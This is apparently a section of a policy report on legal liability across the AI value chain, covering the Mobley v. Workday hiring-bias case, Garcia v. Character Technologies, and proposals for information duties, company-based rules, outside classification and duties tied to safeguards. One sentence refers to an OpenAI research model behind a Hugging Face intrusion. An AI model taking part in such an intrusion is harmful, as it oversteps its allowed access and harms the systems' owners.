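US courts have begun to decide whether a rejected applicant can sue the software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He alleged in his complaint that rejections often arrived within minutes. Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 without suing any employer (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

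Before ruling, Judge Rita Lin asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. An employer that didn't know about the filter might not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor would say that it was not an employer.

In July 2024, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional hiring task, rejecting applicants, to Workday's software. The law firm Seyfarth notes that Lin distinguished such software from spreadsheets and email, whose makers have no delegated responsibility for hiring.

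The agency theory is hard to apply to Workday because an agent normally acts under the control of the person it represents, and employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its scores. Chang answers that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch off features, override a rejection or end the contract. Similarly, a patient can't direct a surgeon's technique but can refuse the operation.

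The theory is useful when human review is only nominal. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer can avoid an audit by making the software's score slightly less important than its other criteria. Chang would look at what recruiters do in practice. If they almost always follow the software's recommendation, Chang would treat its vendor as an agent, even though a person formally makes every decision. Courts have not yet settled this. Chang says a lab that only publishes model weights would stay outside agency law because no employer has delegated anything to it.

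Later rulings extended the case without deciding it:

- In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim on age discrimination. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but the court held that its size was no reason to leave them uninformed.
- In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that a vendor is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, so its liability does not depend on its customer's. The law can also apply when the applicant lives elsewhere, if the vendor runs its software from California.
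- In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The parties were still exchanging evidence.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The ruling on agency decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and it does not bind other courts. Workday also argues that the federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Workday could defeat the age claim on this ground even if it was an agent.

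The software industry will likely object to the cost, since a vendor with thousands of customers could face claims over all of their hiring. Chang replies that staffing agencies have operated under this kind of liability for decades, and that Workday already negotiates who bears legal risk with its more than 10,000 customers. But a three-person vendor has far less bargaining power than Workday when an employer wants the vendor to bear all the risk. Even so, since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly included companies that exercise an employer's functions through automated systems.

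### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A second case concerns Google, a company further from the user. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. Character Technologies' founders had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA, and the complaint alleged that they formed the company partly to get around Google's safety procedures while protecting its brand. Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

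The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) refused in May to dismiss the product liability claims against Google. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its component is itself defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it plays a substantial part in building the component into a product, that integration makes the product defective, and the defect causes the harm.

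Under the court's reasoning, Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud service and chips. The court held that these allegations were enough. A lab that publishes research would therefore not become a component maker just because another company used its published ideas.

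The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models, and alleged that Google had tailored its cloud service to the start-up's needs. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology industry groups, objected that this tailoring meant only that a customer had picked tools from a public catalogue. They argued that companies supplying cloud services, payments or messaging cannot review at scale how customers use those services.

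The court's test exempts routine services and requires more than carelessness about warning signs, so their objection is weaker than it would be against a rule that made every host liable for every customer. But the court could not yet resolve the dispute over what Google supplied, because that required evidence and at this stage it had to accept Garcia's allegations as true.

That evidence never reached a jury. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. Lawyers can cite the 2025 order in other cases, but it is one trial court's reading of Florida law. The order did not establish that Google's technology was defective or that Google was responsible for the death.

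### Information duties for every company

Lawsuits come after the damage, but Meyers and colleagues propose a way to reduce it earlier, which they call value-chain neutrality. Under this principle, a law should not favour one way of organising the value chain over another without a good reason, such as making clear who is accountable. Every company in the chain would have a duty to ensure the others have the information they need to meet their obligations and resolve incidents.

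In the hiring case, a lab that discovered that its model was biased against career breaks would have to warn the vendors using the model. A cloud platform would pass the warning to customers the lab could not identify, and the employer would send the vendor the data needed to look for a pattern. These steps would close most of the gaps in incident reporting, including those for hosts and routers that have no named role.

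Meyers and colleagues would keep roles in some form. Before a product goes on sale, they would still make one company mainly responsible, because otherwise several companies might each run the same tests. The flexible duties would matter most after the sale, when unexpected harms may appear. They also suggest standard forms for reporting incidents and a body to settle disputes between companies over what to share.

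The costs would fall unevenly. A large lab could send one notice to thousands of customers, while a small vendor might need a lawyer to work out what it owed each of a dozen suppliers. Some suppliers also compete with their customers, and a vendor might hesitate to tell a lab about a weakness in its hiring tool if the lab was building its own. Meyers and colleagues therefore want protection for trade secrets and security, as well as rules that keep these exchanges of information within competition law.

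A duty that applies to everyone can be too vague to enforce. If five companies each knew part of a problem, each could say that it expected another to report it. A narrower rule would avoid this by requiring any company that learns of a serious fault in its own product to warn its direct customers within a fixed time. It would miss problems that companies can see only by combining their data, but regulators could easily check compliance.

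### Regulating the company

A law could also attach duties to the company instead of its models or their uses. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The law could cover every company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, and require a review of how each one manages risk across all its work.

Under a regime that examines a lab's procedures, the lab could not avoid regulation by training a model slightly below a compute threshold or keeping it in-house. Such a regime would also suit models that change every night, because the regulator would not have to wait for a release. SB 53's framework duty already works partly this way, but it applies only to a company that has trained a large enough model.

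A spending threshold would leave other gaps. An efficient lab could build a dangerous model while staying below it, and a company could build on someone else's open weights, as Cursor did, without paying for the original training. Large companies could object to having duties because of their size even if their models were harmless. The law would also need an affiliates clause from the start, because a company could otherwise easily avoid its duties by moving research into a separate company.

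Meyers and colleagues mention the number of users as another simple threshold. It reflects how many people a product could harm, and they consider it much harder to manipulate than compute. But it would miss in-house models such as the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which would have had almost no users.

Company-based rules would do little for the rejected applicant, because the vendor may be a small firm with an ordinary product, and the harm comes from how the product is used. Such rules could replace or supplement the rules for frontier models, but not the high-risk rules for hiring.

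### Letting someone else classify the product

Many of the gaps depend on companies classifying themselves. A vendor decides whether its system performs only a minor task, and a New York employer decides whether its score carries enough weight to require an audit. Yew and colleagues cite several scholars who criticise the AI Act for letting providers decide whether its high-risk exemption applies to them.

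A regulator or independent assessor could make the decision instead. This would work best where the company has a strong interest in one answer and an outsider can check the facts. For example, an assessor could find out within a day or two whether a "preparatory" module recommends whom to shortlist.

Checking every product in advance would be slow. If 1,000 vendors claimed the exemption in a year and each check took two days, the checks would take 2,000 working days, or about nine full-time assessors. The staff cost is modest, but a queue could delay small firms with only one product to sell. Randomly checking one claim in 20 would take 100 days. Combined with a serious fine for false claims, it might deter nearly as many of them without delaying other vendors.

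Private assessment would need its own safeguards, because a vendor can choose the assessor most likely to agree with it. In New York, some clients paid for bias audits and then withheld the results. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning the assessor and receiving the result directly.

### Duties for whoever controls a safeguard

Under the last approach, each company would have duties for the safeguards it can operate, whatever its legal role.

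| Safeguard | Who can operate it | What the duty could require |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | The lab, before release | Test whether they work and how cheaply others can remove them |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Whoever runs the servers: lab, host or vendor | Run a filter, or confirm that another company does |
| Tests for unfair ranking | The vendor | Test the tool on realistic applications before selling it |
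| Limits on an AI agent | The employer | Restrict the files it can open and the messages it can send |

This would fill the gap for hosts of open-weight models, and it fits the economic case for giving duties to both the lab and the vendor.

Companies could end up repeating each other's work. If a lab, a host and a vendor each ran a filter that wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes were unrelated, the three filters together would block 5.9% of those prompts. Letting a company confirm that another already runs the filter, rather than run its own, would prevent most of this but require some paperwork.

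Suppliers' lack of knowledge is harder to deal with. A host cannot tell whether an unusual score for a welder in Gdańsk is unfair, and reading every customer's data to find out would threaten privacy. A fair rule would require the host to run general filters and to act once it learns of a specific problem. Similarly, under EU law on online platforms, a host can become liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves up.

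A duty based on control also gives companies a reason to give up control. A lab that had to monitor its hosted model could publish the weights instead, and a platform that had to investigate its logs could stop keeping them. To prevent this, the law would have to cover the decision to give up control. For example, it could require a lab to assess, before releasing weights, what could go wrong once it can no longer filter, monitor or withdraw the model.

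Developers of open models would object most to a required assessment before release. Meyers and colleagues warn that duties linked to later uses may discourage openness. An assessment before release is easier to justify than responsibility for everything that happens afterwards, since it requires only work the lab can do. It would still be expensive for a university group or a small company. The law could limit the requirement to models with dangerous capabilities, but regulators would then need a better way to identify those models than training compute.
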